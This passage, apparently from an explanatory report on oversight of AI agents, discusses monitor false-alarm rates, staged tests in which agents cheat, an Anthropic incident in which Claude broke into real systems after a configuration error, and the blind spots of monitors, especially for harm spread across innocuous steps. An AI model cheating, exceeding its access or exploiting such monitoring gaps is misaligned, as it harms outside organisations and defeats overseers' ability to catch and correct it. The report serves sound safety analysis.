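With the same monitor, almost all flags on the worst model would be correct, compared with fewer than half on the best. A company that changes its planner should therefore expect the share of false alarms its reviewers see to change, even if the monitor stays the same. Knowing the developer doesn't reliably predict a model's rate, since the three Google models in the table have rates that differ almost eightfold.

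These are staged tests, and Gray Swan chose scenarios that give agents an opportunity to cheat, so the rates in ordinary work are probably different. A forbidden shortcut also usually spoils only the task, and a model that never cheats could still schedule the hospital's three steps for the same week by accident. The figures are more relevant to planners that knowingly cause harm. InternetUA mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. But nobody has shown that a model's cheating rate predicts how often it writes catastrophic plans.

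### Harms that nobody has found

All of these records leave out harms that nobody noticed, and a search by Anthropic shows how easily that happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was supposed to be in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error gave it access, and it broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July. In August, staff collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

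Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring about this kind of incident, but the search would have missed anything that the first scan didn't pick out or that Claude didn't recognise. Reviewing the test plans would have revealed the danger only if somebody had checked whether the simulation was cut off from the internet.

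Other organisations acknowledge the same limit. The UK's AISI uses an AI monitor to count how often models cheat in its tests, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. OpenAI's monitor has produced no top-level alerts, but that result also depends on what it can recognise. Suppose the monitor checked 20 million trajectories and would catch 80% of the most serious cases. Finding none would then show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one trajectory in 5 million was a case of this kind. If it would catch only 20%, the figure would be about one in 1.3 million. If it couldn't recognise the harm at all, finding none would provide no evidence of how often the harm occurred.

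Harm that comes from a combination of steps is especially likely to be missing from these records. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges that Anthropic can study single actions by agents that other companies build on its models, but cannot reconstruct how those actions fit together over time. In such data, the hospital's three steps would appear as a maintenance booking, a file transfer and an equipment removal, with nothing to connect them.
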